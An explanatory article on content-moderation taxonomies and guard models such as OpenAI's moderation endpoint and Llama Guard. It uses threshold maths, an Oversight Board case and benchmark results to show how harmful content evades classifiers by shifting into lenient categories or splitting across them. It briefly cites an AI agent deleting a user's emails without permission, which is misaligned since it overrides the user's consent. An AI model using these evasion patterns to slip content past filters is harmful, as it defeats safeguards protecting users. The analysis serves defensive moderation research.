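# Harmful content that evades moderation by crossing policy categories

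## How moderation systems sort harm into categories, and where content can escape

Content moderation means finding and acting on material that the law or a platform's rules prohibit. Social networks moderate what their users post, and companies that run AI models moderate the requests people send and the answers the models give. There is too much material for people to read all of it, so many operators run it through a machine-learning classifier first and send only part of it to human moderators.

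A moderation classifier usually checks content against a list of policy categories. Each policy category is a kind of prohibited content defined in a written policy, such as hate speech or self-harm, and the full list with its definitions is the taxonomy. Harmful content can get past such a system because it resembles a neighbouring category that the operator treats more leniently (category shift), or because its harm is spread over several categories and it scores only moderately in each (category splitting). It can also get past because no category in the taxonomy describes it.

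### From a taxonomy to a decision

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that software developers can call to check text and images, is a good running example because OpenAI has published its categories and much of its design. The design goes back to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Its taxonomy had five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three more covered the most severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. A single language model read the text, and eight small networks on top of it, called heads, each produced the score for one category. Markov and colleagues also tried one shared output layer that produced all eight scores, and found that separate heads were better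 at keeping the categories from interfering with each other.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced a successor built on GPT-4o. It reads images as well as text and has two new categories for advice on wrongdoing, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Since the 2022 design OpenAI had also added three subcategories, for threatening harassment, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions. Together, these additions bring the original eight categories to 13. The table below combines the category list in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide with the accuracy figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

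| Category | What it covers | Inputs | AUPRC (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | harassing language towards any target | text | 0.832 |
| harassment/threatening | the same, with violence or serious harm | text | 0.637 |
| hate | hate based on race, religion, gender and similar traits | text | 0.790 |
| hate/threatening | the same, with violence or serious harm | text | 0.711 |
| illicit | advice on committing illicit acts | text | 0.747 |
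| illicit/violent | the same, with violence or getting a weapon | text | 0.725 |
| self-harm | promoting or depicting self-harm | text, images | 0.841 |
| self-harm/intent | a speaker's own self-harm or plans for it | text, images | 0.826 |
| self-harm/instructions | encouraging self-harm or advising on methods | text, images | 0.673 |
| sexual | content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services | text, images | 0.950 |
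| sexual/minors | sexual content that includes someone under 18 | text | 0.872 |
| violence | death, violence or injury | text, images | 0.875 |
| violence/graphic | the same in graphic detail | text, images | 0.822 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a head ranks harmful items above harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Raising one usually lowers the other, and AUPRC averages precision across all levels of recall. A perfect score is 1. AUPRC tends to be lower for rare categories however good the head is, so comparisons between categories are rough, but every subcategory in the table scores below its parent.

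Each head gives a score between 0 and 1 and flags the content if that score is above a threshold. In OpenAI's sample, a frame from a war film, the violence head returns 0.86 and flags the frame, the graphic-violence head returns 0.38 and does not, and every other score is below 0.01. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds. In a thread on its developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one contributor asked OpenAI to return them with each result, since developers who want to adjust the system must otherwise guess.

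One threshold for all heads is rarely the best choice. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, point out that 0.42 may be a high score from one head and an unremarkable one from another. In a test on a Korean hate speech dataset with nine subtasks, they required a precision of 0.95. A uniform threshold of 0.5 did not reach it, but thresholds tuned separately for each subtask did, and caught about 85% of the harmful items.

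The last step combines the separate answers. Son and colleagues write it as a logical formula that each operator can choose. A platform for children might remove an image if it shows a child AND (a weapon OR physical violence). The commonest formula is a plain chain of ORs, the any-category rule: block the content if at least one head exceeds its threshold. With scores s and thresholds t, the rule is

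block if s₁ > t₁ or s₂ > t₂ or … or sₙ > tₙ.

If all the thresholds are equal, only the highest score matters. Mistral, a French AI company, offers developers a blocking service that follows this pattern. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a developer can attach several guardrails to a request, each with its own threshold per category, and the service blocks the request if any guardrail fires.

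OpenAI is more cautious about how developers should use its scores. Its response contains an overall field named `flagged`, a yes or no for each category, and the 13 scores. OpenAI advises developers to start with `flagged` for a first pass, then use the categories and scores for logging, audit trails, routing and human review. It tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, partly because a model's refusal can trigger a flag merely by discussing the harmful thing it refuses to help with. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to retune thresholds they set by hand.

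### Category shift

Category shift means changing content so that it resembles a neighbouring category, or a permitted use, while the harm remains. Hate and harassment, for example, can differ only in who is targeted. Under OpenAI's definitions, abuse aimed at people for their religion is hate, while the same abuse aimed at chess players is harassment.

Suppose a post scores 0.8 for hate, and its author rewrites it until it scores 0.2 for hate and 0.8 for harassment. If both heads have a threshold of 0.5 and both lead to blocking, the any-category rule still blocks the post, and the only change is that its label is no longer accurate. The shift helps the author when the score from the original head drops below its threshold and the new category is more lenient in some way.

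The new category may have a higher threshold. If the harassment threshold were 0.9, the rewritten post would pass. Differences this large are common because services let developers set the thresholds. Mistral's sample of a blocked request uses thresholds of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm and 1.0 for violence and hate. A threshold of 1.0 turns a category off, so content that moved from self-harm to violence under those settings would go undetected.

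A category can also lack a detector for one kind of input. Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories cover only text, and OpenAI states that an image sent without text scores 0 in them. A harassing picture with no violent, sexual or self-harm content therefore matches no category that covers images.

The consequences may differ even when both categories lead to blocking. OpenAI reports every instance of child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, to the US clearing house NCMEC, and immediately bans the accounts involved. Some other violations do not carry that penalty. If a classifier puts an item from this category in another one, the system may still block it without triggering the report or the ban. Misfiling can also affect human review. If an operator routes items to moderators by category, as OpenAI suggests, each queue has its own instructions and urgency, so a misfiled item reaches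 moderators who are looking for something else.

Of the categories that harmful content can cross into, permitted uses are the most lenient. Markov and colleagues' taxonomy permits sex education and medical material, hate speech quoted for commentary, and neutral depictions of violence. They also noted that a death threat may be acceptable in fiction. Teachers, doctors and novelists need such exemptions, but each one also shows how harmful content could be disguised to pass moderation.

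A neighbouring policy category can be easier to evade simply because its detector is weaker. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset of safety rules and test cases from many domains, supports this. Its tests took items that five leading guard models (models that judge whether a request or an answer breaks a policy) had all flagged correctly, and then disguised them. The models were harder to fool in the most severe risk categories than in the milder ones. Attackers who move content towards a milder category may therefore face both a lighter penalty and a weaker detector. This is an inference from the results, since the tests disguised items but did not move them from one category to another.

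### Category splitting

Category splitting can let harmful content through even when no single head is completely wrong. Each category gets only a share of the evidence, so each score stays under its threshold. If three categories each have a threshold of 0.5, a text that scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 passes under the any-category rule.

Whether that is a mistake depends on something the three scores do not contain. Assume they are calibrated, so that among all texts scoring 0.45 for a category, 45% really do belong to it. (OpenAI says it calibrated its 2024 model with this aim.) If the three questions are independent, meaning that the answer to one tells us nothing about the others, then the chance that none of the categories applies is 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.23. The chance that at least one applies is

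1 − 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.77.

On that reading the text very probably breaks some policy, and the system has let it through.

Suppose instead that all three heads are reacting to the same cue, such as a single ambiguous threat. If the threat is serious, the first category applies, and perhaps the others with it, but if it is a joke, none does. Because the scores share a cue, the second and third add no new evidence, and the chance that at least one category applies may be only 0.45, the highest of the three scores. Passing the text would then be consistent with a threshold of 0.5. The right decision can therefore differ even when the three scores are the same.

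Adding up the scores does not fix this. The sum here is 1.15, which cannot be a probability. Sums also count the same evidence more than once where categories overlap, as they do by design in OpenAI's taxonomy. In the war-film sample, violence and graphic violence add up to 1.24, but because graphic violence is a kind of violence, the chance that at least one of them applies is just the violence score, 0.86. A harmless text that scored 0.04 in each of the 13 categories would total 0.52 and exceed a threshold of 0.5 for the sum.

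A better rule would account for how the categories overlap, which varies from pair to pair. In the data behind *Lost in Localization* (2025), which describes a multilingual safety benchmark called RabakBench, physical violence and the more severe level of hate had the strongest overlap. This is unsurprising because the definition of severe hate includes violence against protected groups. Self-harm and the milder level of hate mostly occurred alone. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) encodes such relationships as logical rules between categories. It compares this approach with a baseline that takes the maximum category score, which is the any-category rule with a common threshold.

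Content often breaks several policies at once, even when no one is trying to evade moderation. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets under one taxonomy of 15 categories and found that 35.17% of the unsafe samples fell into more than one. In the test set of *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, the share is 81%, but the items were chosen for that property, so the figure does not estimate how common such content is in practice. A post that is plainly both hateful and violent triggers two classifier heads and is easier to catch than a post that breaks only one policy. Neither percentage measures splitting, which concerns the smaller, unmeasured group of items whose harm is clear only when a reader takes the parts together.

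### Content that fits no category

A moderation taxonomy is written at a particular time and leaves out some harms. Before September 2024, OpenAI's moderation endpoint had no category for advice on committing crimes, so a request for help with shoplifting fit no category unless it was also violent, hateful or sexual. Taxonomies also differ between companies. Mistral's eleven categories include personal data, tailored medical, legal and financial advice, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, none of which has its own category at OpenAI. Mistral has no general category for harassment. It covers bullying under hate, and only when the bullying relates to a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Non-threatening abuse of a chess player would be harassment under OpenAI's taxonomy but has no obvious place in Mistral's.

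*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measures one such gap. The study ran four filters, of the kind used to remove unwanted text from training data, and three guard models on the same sentences, then examined those that no filter flagged. Among the unflagged sentences that Meta's Llama Guard judged unsafe, it assigned 34.7% to intellectual property and 33.9% to privacy. None of the four filters had a category for either. A hate speech filter would miss a leaked address even if it identified hate speech perfectly. Llama Guard is itself a classifier, so some of the sentences it judged unsafe may be false positives.

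New uses of AI create harms that existing categories don't cover. Mo and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. The emails and the agent's messages may contain nothing hateful, violent or sexual, and the deletion is not a cyberattack in the usual sense. It is harmful because the user did not permit it, which a head trained on prohibited kinds of text isn't trained to detect.

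### Why operators do not simply lower the thresholds

With thresholds of 0.25, the split text above would have set off all three heads. The cost of that repair falls on harmless content. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags, and under the any-category rule each additional head adds its own errors. If 13 heads each have a false-positive rate of 1% and err independently, the share of harmless content that at least one of them flags is

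1 − 0.99¹³ = 0.12.

If each head correctly passes 99% of harmless texts, the whole system would block about one harmless text in eight. For the system to block only 1% of harmless texts, each head would have to wrongly flag only about 0.08% of them, or one in 1,300.

False positives are a bigger problem because most content is harmless. When Markov and colleagues drew random samples from OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% fell into any of their harm categories. At that rate, 10,000 items would include about 340 harmful ones and 9,660 harmless ones. With a combined false-positive rate of 12%, the 13 heads would wrongly flag nearly 1,200 items. Even if the system caught every harmful item, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. For a rare category, the share would be even smaller. Hateful threats made up 0.03% of the random samples, or three items in 10,000, while a head with a 1% false-positive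 rate would flag about a hundred harmless ones.

The 12% figure also assumes that the heads' errors are independent. If all 13 heads wrongly flagged the same harmless texts, the combined rate would stay at 1%, and real systems fall somewhere between the two. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set pairs of safety monitors to a 1% false-positive rate each. The pair that missed the fewest harmful requests flagged 1.8% of harmless ones between them, compared with the 1.99% expected from independent errors. These monitors were complete detectors. The heads of a single classifier share a language model, so their errors may well overlap more. Still, the small overlap in Karne's results suggests that 12% is a reasonable warning, even if the actual rate would be lower.

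Operators therefore tend to set high thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that guard models in production run at a small false-positive rate to avoid blocking ordinary users. High thresholds leave a wide range of middling scores that don't trigger a flag, and content whose harm is split across categories falls in that range.

### Why categories exist at all

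Categories serve purposes that a single score for overall harm cannot. An operator might still prefer a single score because harmful content can escape through the gaps between categories, and some newer designs do compute one.

The law treats different harms differently. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends dedicated tools, such as those that match uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, along with human review, record-keeping and reports to the authorities. Duties vary by country. The guidance states that the general moderation endpoint is no substitute for these measures. An operator could not tell from a score of 0.9 for "harmful" which of these duties it has.

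Users also need to know what they did wrong. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or restricts someone's content must send them a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement must include the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and the facts and circumstances of the decision, so that the user can understand and potentially challenge it. A user whose post is labeled hate speech can argue about the definition of hate speech on appeal, but it is hard to see what they could argue about if the decision rested on a total harm score.

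Separate categories also make a system easier to build and adjust. Markov and colleagues found that subcategories reduced disagreement among the people labelling their training data, and that scoring labellers category by category showed where they needed more instruction. They wanted categories to be as mutually exclusive as possible so that labellers would face fewer doubtful cases. In practice, categories can overlap. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset with its own taxonomy, assumes that they often do, and merges some into broader themes before measuring how accurately its models name the category.

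Policies also differ between countries and products, and they change. According to Son and colleagues, a platform that trains one model directly on its final decisions must relabel the data and retrain the model each time its policy changes. If the platform uses separate scores for narrow subtasks, it can keep the models and change the formula that combines the scores, or adjust a few thresholds. On data from Azar, a live social platform, tuning ten thresholds found 6.5% more of the target content than thresholds set by the platform's own experts, at the same precision of 0.985.

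## A Facebook post between the hate speech and suicide policies

Human moderators also work category by category, so harmful posts can get past them in some of the same ways they get past classifiers. A case from Poland is unusually well documented because it went to the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not.

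In April 2023 a Facebook user posted an image of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text was a pun on hanging curtains and suicide by hanging, and a line above it read "spring cleaning", followed by a heart. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile. The Board later concluded that the post encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, although it neither named them nor mentioned suicide directly.

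### Twelve reports and three human reviews

According to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, 11 users reported the post a total of 12 times in April and May 2023. Meta's automated systems closed ten of these reports without sending them to a person. The other two, both under the suicide and self-injury policy, went to human reviewers. Both reviewers decided the post broke no rules and did not escalate it.

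Three users then appealed. A reviewer considered the one appeal made under the suicide policy and upheld the decision to leave the post up. The automated systems closed the other two, which were made under the hate speech policy. People at Meta had therefore looked at the post three times, each time because of a complaint about suicide, and had not seen any of the hate speech complaints.

One of the users who had reported the post appealed to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, decided that it broke both policies, and removed it. Meta disabled the poster's account in August 2023 because of several earlier violations. The Board formally overturned Meta's original decision on January 16, 2024, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024).

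### How each policy missed the post

Meta's policy defined hate speech as a direct attack on people, rather than concepts or institutions, on the basis of a protected characteristic such as gender identity. This distinction lets people criticise ideas and beliefs, but in this post the target appeared only as a flag. Meta told the Board that it would treat an attack on a flag alone as an attack on a concept, which its rules allow.

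After the Board took up the case, Meta changed its position and reasoned that the pun had to be about transgender people, because a concept cannot hang itself. It now read the post as a statement in favour of a protected group's death by suicide, which belonged in Tier 1, the most severe level of the hate speech policy.

The suicide policy banned content that promotes or encourages suicide, and Meta's internal guidelines defined promotion as speaking positively of it. Meta told the Board that the policy made no distinction between encouraging one person and encouraging a group. All three reviewers still failed to recognise the post as encouragement, so the Board thought the policy should mention groups more explicitly. The policy's wording is a plausible reason for the reviewers' mistake, but they may instead have missed the pun.

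To see a violation of either policy, a reviewer had to combine the pun, which seemed to belong under the suicide policy, with the flag, which seemed to belong under the hate speech policy. Taken separately, the text is a joke about curtains and the picture is a flag hanging in a window. This resembles category splitting, but Meta has not published the post's classifier scores, so there is no way to tell whether it scored just below the threshold in both categories.

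### Queues, scores and duplicate reports

Meta cannot have a person read every report, so it chooses which content to send to reviewers mainly by its severity, its virality (how many views it has gathered) and how likely it is to break a policy. The first hate speech report on the Polish post received low scores for severity and virality, so it did not go to a reviewer. The low virality score was reasonable for a post with fewer than 50 reactions, but the severity score was badly wrong, since Meta later placed the post in its most severe tier of hate speech.

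That mistake then affected the other hate speech complaints. When several users report the same content, Meta merges the reports to keep its decisions consistent, which it calls deduplication. It closed the later hate speech reports and both hate speech appeals because of deduplication. The Oversight Board accepted that the practice is reasonable at Meta's scale, but pointed out that it puts more pressure on the first determination, which decides the outcome of every report grouped with it. Here, no person had reviewed the first hate speech report. An automated system had only given it a low priority.

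Merging reports can also lose evidence, because eleven complaints about a post with so few reactions are themselves a warning. The Board listed five signs that Meta had missed: the number of complaints, how high that number was for a post with so little reach, the pun, the "spring cleaning" line and the user's profile. It suggested that Meta could use information such as the profile when it calculates severity.

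A large number of reports still does not guarantee that a person will review a post. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* describes a video that 209 users reported in November 2025 for violations including fraud and hateful conduct. Meta's systems sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the video up.

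### Would the right queue have helped?

The three reviewers who saw the post were handling suicide complaints, but Meta told the Board that reviewers have the training and tools to "assess and act" on content outside their assigned queue. If so, any of them could have removed the post as hate speech, and routing alone does not explain the failure.

Meta also said that leaving the post up was consistent with "a strict application of our internal guidelines" on hate speech. A reviewer in the hate speech queue who applied the same guidelines strictly would presumably have left it up too.

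I would still not rule out the queue as part of the explanation.

Reviewers are allowed to act on other violations when they open a suicide complaint, but they are probably thinking about suicide and may not look for anything else without a prompt. To find out, Meta would have to send the same posts to the hate speech and suicide queues and compare the decisions.

Later cases suggest that sending a post to the right review queue is often not enough to get it removed. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerned two posts that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Twelve people reported one and 62 reported the other, citing the correct policy. Meta did not prioritise either post for human review at first, and when users appealed, human reviewers left both up. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with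 language and tools. It had assigned one of the posts, from Brazil, to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

The Polish case shows that a post can break two policies and stay up through 12 reports and three human reviews. It does not show how often posts fall between policies, since the Board chooses cases for what can be learned from them. It also does not show how much routing, guidance and individual judgement each contributed, because all three went wrong together.

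### The Board's diagnosis

The Board concluded that the main problem was enforcement, since the policies already prohibited the post. It called the post an example of "malign creativity", a term that the Wilson Center, a US research institute, coined in its work on gendered and sexualised abuse. The term covers coded language, context-dependent memes and other tactics for avoiding detection. Experts consulted by the Board did not find that curtains were a recurring code for transgender people, so a list of known hateful phrases and symbols would probably have missed the post. The Board found that the user intended to encourage discrimination and violence. It is less clear whether the user also chose the pun to get past moderators.

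Blaming enforcement is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that the reviewers had followed its guidelines. If they had, the guidelines were partly at fault. Meta did not let the Board publish the details, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the error came from the guidelines and how much from the reviewers.

The Board made two formal recommendations:

1. Meta should state on its suicide policy page that the policy forbids encouraging suicide among an identifiable group of people.
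2. Meta should tell reviewers that a flag representing a gender identity can stand for the people who have that identity, even if the image shows no human figure.

Both recommendations concern wording, although the Board had mostly blamed other problems. It also urged Meta to improve its classifiers and reviewer training, and to always prioritise the most severe hate speech for review, but did not make these formal recommendations. The Board had been more specific about routing in an earlier case on paid posts. It asked for a way to check such posts against all applicable policies, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, and Meta lists that work as complete.

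### What Meta has changed since

Meta agreed to the first recommendation but carried it out in a different policy. In *Polish Post Targeting Trans People*, updated in March 2024, Meta said it was changing its hate speech rules to prohibit calls for suicide among protected groups, and argued that its suicide policy already covered groups. Meta now marks the recommendation as complete. However, the Board had said it would judge completion by new wording in the suicide policy, and that policy, *Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders*, still does not state that its ban on encouraging suicide covers groups.

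The choice of policy matters for groups that the hate speech rules do not protect. Reviewers would have to remove a post urging chess players to kill themselves under the suicide policy, which again does not explicitly mention groups. Under that policy, Meta also restricts posts that mock suicide as a concept to adults, but removes posts that mock its victims. A reviewer who took the Polish post for a joke about suicide in general might therefore restrict it instead of removing it.

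Meta studied the second recommendation in 2024 and rejected it. In its report on the second half of that year, Meta said that enforcing its rules based on flags alone could remove legitimate speech. The Board had asked for something narrower, in which a flag would identify the target but the post would still need to contain an attack that broke the rules. Meta's concern still has some force, because once a flag stands for people, an insult to the flag can count as an insult to them.

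In January 2025 Meta also loosened its hate speech rules and renamed the policy Hateful Conduct. The policy still bans "calls and hopes" for a protected group's suicide, so the main ground for removing the Polish post remains. The earlier wording also covered statements that advocated or supported harm, and a pun that celebrates suicide fits that description more easily than it fits a call or a hope.

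Meta's current rules no longer contain two other prohibitions the Board relied on. One barred users from declaring their own intolerance of a protected group, and the Board applied it to the profile. The other barred them from saying that a protected characteristic shouldn't exist, and the Board applied it to "spring cleaning". The Board later asked Meta to assess how the January 2025 changes could harm LGBTQIA+ people. In August 2026 Meta still listed that request as "Assessing Feasibility".

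Meta told the Oversight Board that since January 2025 it has relied on user reports and alerts from partner organisations to remove hateful conduct, and no longer removes it on automated detection alone, though it may make exceptions in countries in crisis. It also uses large language models more widely as a second check, mainly on content its systems have already flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals, but it would do little for a post like the Polish one, which users had reported but Meta's systems had not marked for removal.

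### A later case with two targets

In September 2026 the Oversight Board decided another case in which users reported content under one policy and the Board found that it violated a different one. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerned an apparently AI-generated video that showed a Scottish local councillor welcoming refugees while accusing them of rape. The councillor and another user reported it as bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not send the reports or the later appeals to a human reviewer.

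The video could have harmed both the councillor whose likeness it used and the refugees it accused. The Board agreed with Meta that the bullying policy did not require removal, because it gives public figures less protection than private individuals. But a majority found that the video broke the Hateful Conduct policy by accusing refugees, as a group, of serious sexual crimes.

Routing explains even less here than in the Polish case, because Meta's specialists considered the video under the bullying, hateful conduct and misinformation policies after the Board selected it, and found no violation. They took the accusation to be about some refugees, not all or most, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*. A minority of the Board also rejected the hate speech finding, arguing that the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and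 that political speech should have a higher threshold for removal.

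## Llama Guard measured category by category

The Facebook cases do not show how often harm gets past Meta's internal moderation system or in which categories, because outsiders cannot test that system on posts of their choosing. Meta does let anyone download Llama Guard, a family of guard models, and several research groups have tested it and its competitors on prompts with a known policy category.

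### How Llama Guard arrives at a category

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a general language model with 7 billion parameters to moderate conversations by reading them alongside a written policy. The developer supplies a numbered list of policy categories with their definitions, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the AI's answer. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", adds a second line with the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the answer, with the number for criminal planning.

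Llama Guard 3 uses the same format with a longer list. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 13 categories, from violent crimes to false information about elections, and a fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters, for the version with 8 billion parameters (8B). Developers can rewrite the definitions or supply their own categories, and later guard models have expanded this option.

A developer can decide whether to block content without using the categories named in Llama Guard's output. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the classifier score is the probability that the output begins with "unsafe", and developers can apply a threshold to it. Llama Guard gives one score for the whole list of categories, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint gives 13. A single score could in principle help against category splitting, because weak evidence of hate, violence and self-harm could all raise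 it. Whether it does in practice probably depends on how much mixed harm the training data contained.

The first Llama Guard's training data had no labels for mixed harm. Inan and colleagues started from 13,997 labelled prompts, and the counts for the six categories and the safe prompts add up to that number, so no prompt had two categories. Criminal planning applied only to items that fit none of the other five categories, yet it accounted for 3,915 of the 6,769 harmful prompts, while suicide and self-harm had only 89.

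Inan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard to judge each text only by the list of categories it received. They took harmful examples, deleted the violated categories from the list, and changed the correct output to "safe". This makes the model easier to adapt, but it also means the model is trained to label harmful content "safe" if the developer's list doesn't cover it.

### Naming the category and catching the harm

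*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3 category by category. All ten authors are affiliated with Quickium, a Brazilian technology company, and they wanted a safety classifier small enough to run without a graphics processor. Quickium has an interest in its own small models doing well, but the authors do not claim to have beaten Llama Guard.

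The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 labeled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. Smaller models were then trained to reproduce those labels, a technique called distillation. The smaller neural models had 4 million to 500 million parameters. The test set had 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, with labels that did not come from Llama Guard. Many of the harmless prompts were deliberately chosen because they look like violations. Every threshold was set to 0.5.

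The test's seven categories group the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a public AI safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The table below gives F1 scores on the 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, the most balanced part of the test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the seven categories. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, is one of the small models trained on Llama Guard's labels.

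| Category | What it covers | Prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | instructions for violence and weapons | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | attacks on groups, false claims about real people | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | explicit content, sexual crimes, child abuse | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.646 |
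| Self-harm | encouragement or instructions | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | personal data, confidential material | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | medical, legal, financial and other advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | fraud, cybercrime, drug offences | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.323 |
| **Macro-F1** | | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.545 | 0.500 |

The results look better when only the decision to block is scored. With any violated category counted as a block, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 4,241 of the 5,761 harmful prompts (73.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 29 of the 600 harmless ones (4.8%). DistilBERT caught more of the harmful prompts (77.1%) but wrongly flagged 10.3% of the harmless ones.

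Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude from these results that naming the right category is much harder than recognising that something is harmful. It is plausible that naming the category is harder, but how much harder is difficult to judge because 0.556 and 73.6% measure different things on different prompts.

If Llama Guard labels a hateful prompt as an illicit act, the decision to block it is still correct, but the F1 scores of both categories fall because the error lowers recall for hate and precision for illicit acts. Macro-F1 gives the 76 prompts for harmful advice as much weight as the 300 for sexual content, while the recall of 73.6% counts every prompt equally. That recall covers all 5,761 harmful prompts, including 3,000 with adversarial phrasing, whereas the table covers only 1,176. Recall needs to be read with the false-positive rate because it ignores false alarms, so a model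 that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%.

On the block-or-pass decision, over 99% of the prompts that Llama Guard flagged were harmful, but the test contained almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. In traffic like OpenAI's, where only 3.4% of items were harmful, only about 35% of flags would be correct for a guard with the same recall and false-positive rate. The real share might be higher, because most harmless traffic looks less suspicious than the harmless prompts in this test.

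### Why "harmful advice" collapsed

The models were far worse at detecting harmful advice on the full benchmark than in the table. F1 was about 0.20 and recall about 0.14, so they identified roughly one such prompt in seven. A network with 4 million parameters and Llama Guard, with 8 billion, had much the same results.

The category is broader than its counterpart in AILuminate, which covers specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues added other harm that takes the form of advice. When models misclassified a prompt in this category, they mostly labelled it "safe", apparently because the advice did not look harmful by itself, or "illicit acts", because they detected the act that the advice was about.

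The authors conclude that the taxonomy is at fault. They see advice as a way of delivering a harmful act, so they think it should not be listed beside fraud and violence as a separate kind of harm. Guidance on committing fraud is both advice and fraud, so a system that must choose one label has no good option. The authors propose limiting the advice category to specialised advice and filing guidance on committing an act under the act itself.

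The failure's consistency across model sizes, which they cite as support, is weaker evidence than it looks. The small models learned from Llama Guard's labels, so they would be expected to share its blind spots, as the authors acknowledge elsewhere. Llama Guard also has no code for the part of the category that the authors added. Meta defines specialised advice as financial, medical or legal, and Llama Guard would normally file guidance on fraud under non-violent crimes, which the study counts as illicit acts. The small models therefore had hardly any training examples of the broader category, and more parameters would not have made up for that.

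This explanation also points to a mismatch between categories, so it supports the same repair, though that may not be enough. The F1 for harmful advice was only 0.29 to 0.42 even on the AILuminate prompts, which should contain only the narrow kind of advice because their labels come from AILuminate's own hazards. Nobody has measured how well the converted labels match human judgement, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the test.

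### Most misses come out as "safe"

When the models in the August study made an error on a harmful prompt, they usually output "safe" rather than the wrong category, which suggests that most harmful prompts did not escape by resembling a neighbouring category. The models most often missed hate and defamation in this way, followed by illicit acts. The clearest confusion between neighbouring categories was between violent and non-violent crime, with each mistaken for the other.

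This also narrows the apparent gap between detecting harm and assigning it the right category. Llama Guard 3 8B marked 26.4% of the harmful prompts as safe and flagged the other 73.6%. If these misses outnumbered wrong labels, it gave fewer than 26.4% of the prompts a wrong category and more than 47% the right one. If they outnumbered wrong labels by a wide margin, as the authors report, the share given the right category would be much closer to 73.6%. Much of the low macro-F1 would then come from a few weak categories, because macro-F1 weights all categories equally.

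For an operator who only wants to block harmful content, silent misses matter more than wrong labels, since the any-category rule still blocks a mislabelled prompt. Categories may still contribute to these misses. A harmful request that passes for ordinary advice has shifted into a permitted use, so it is labelled "safe". A request whose harm is split across categories could get the same label, because DistilBERT outputs "safe" whether its category scores are just below the threshold or zero. Readers could tell these cases apart only if the scores below the threshold were published.

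The test also included no attacks designed to move content between categories. Its results show how models fail on difficult prompts, and an attacker who knew the taxonomy might produce a different pattern of failures.

The authors suggest making the models more sensitive, though this would cause more false alarms. They did not tune the thresholds themselves because their development prompts were all harmful, so lowering the thresholds would have improved the results even if it also meant blocking many harmless prompts in practice. They did find that the training data affects sensitivity. When they trained one of the smallest models without giving rare categories extra weight, it had too few examples of those categories and defaulted to "safe". Its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and its recall over all harmful prompts fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

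### Almost no examples of overlap

Llama Guard's labels and test could not show whether these models recognise a text that breaks two policies. Of the 25,997 harmful labels in the main training set, only 13 (0.05%) had two categories. No label in the additional training data for research use or in the test had two. The smaller models could hardly learn which harms occur together from 13 examples. If one of them had correctly named two categories for a test prompt, the scoring would have counted the second as an error.

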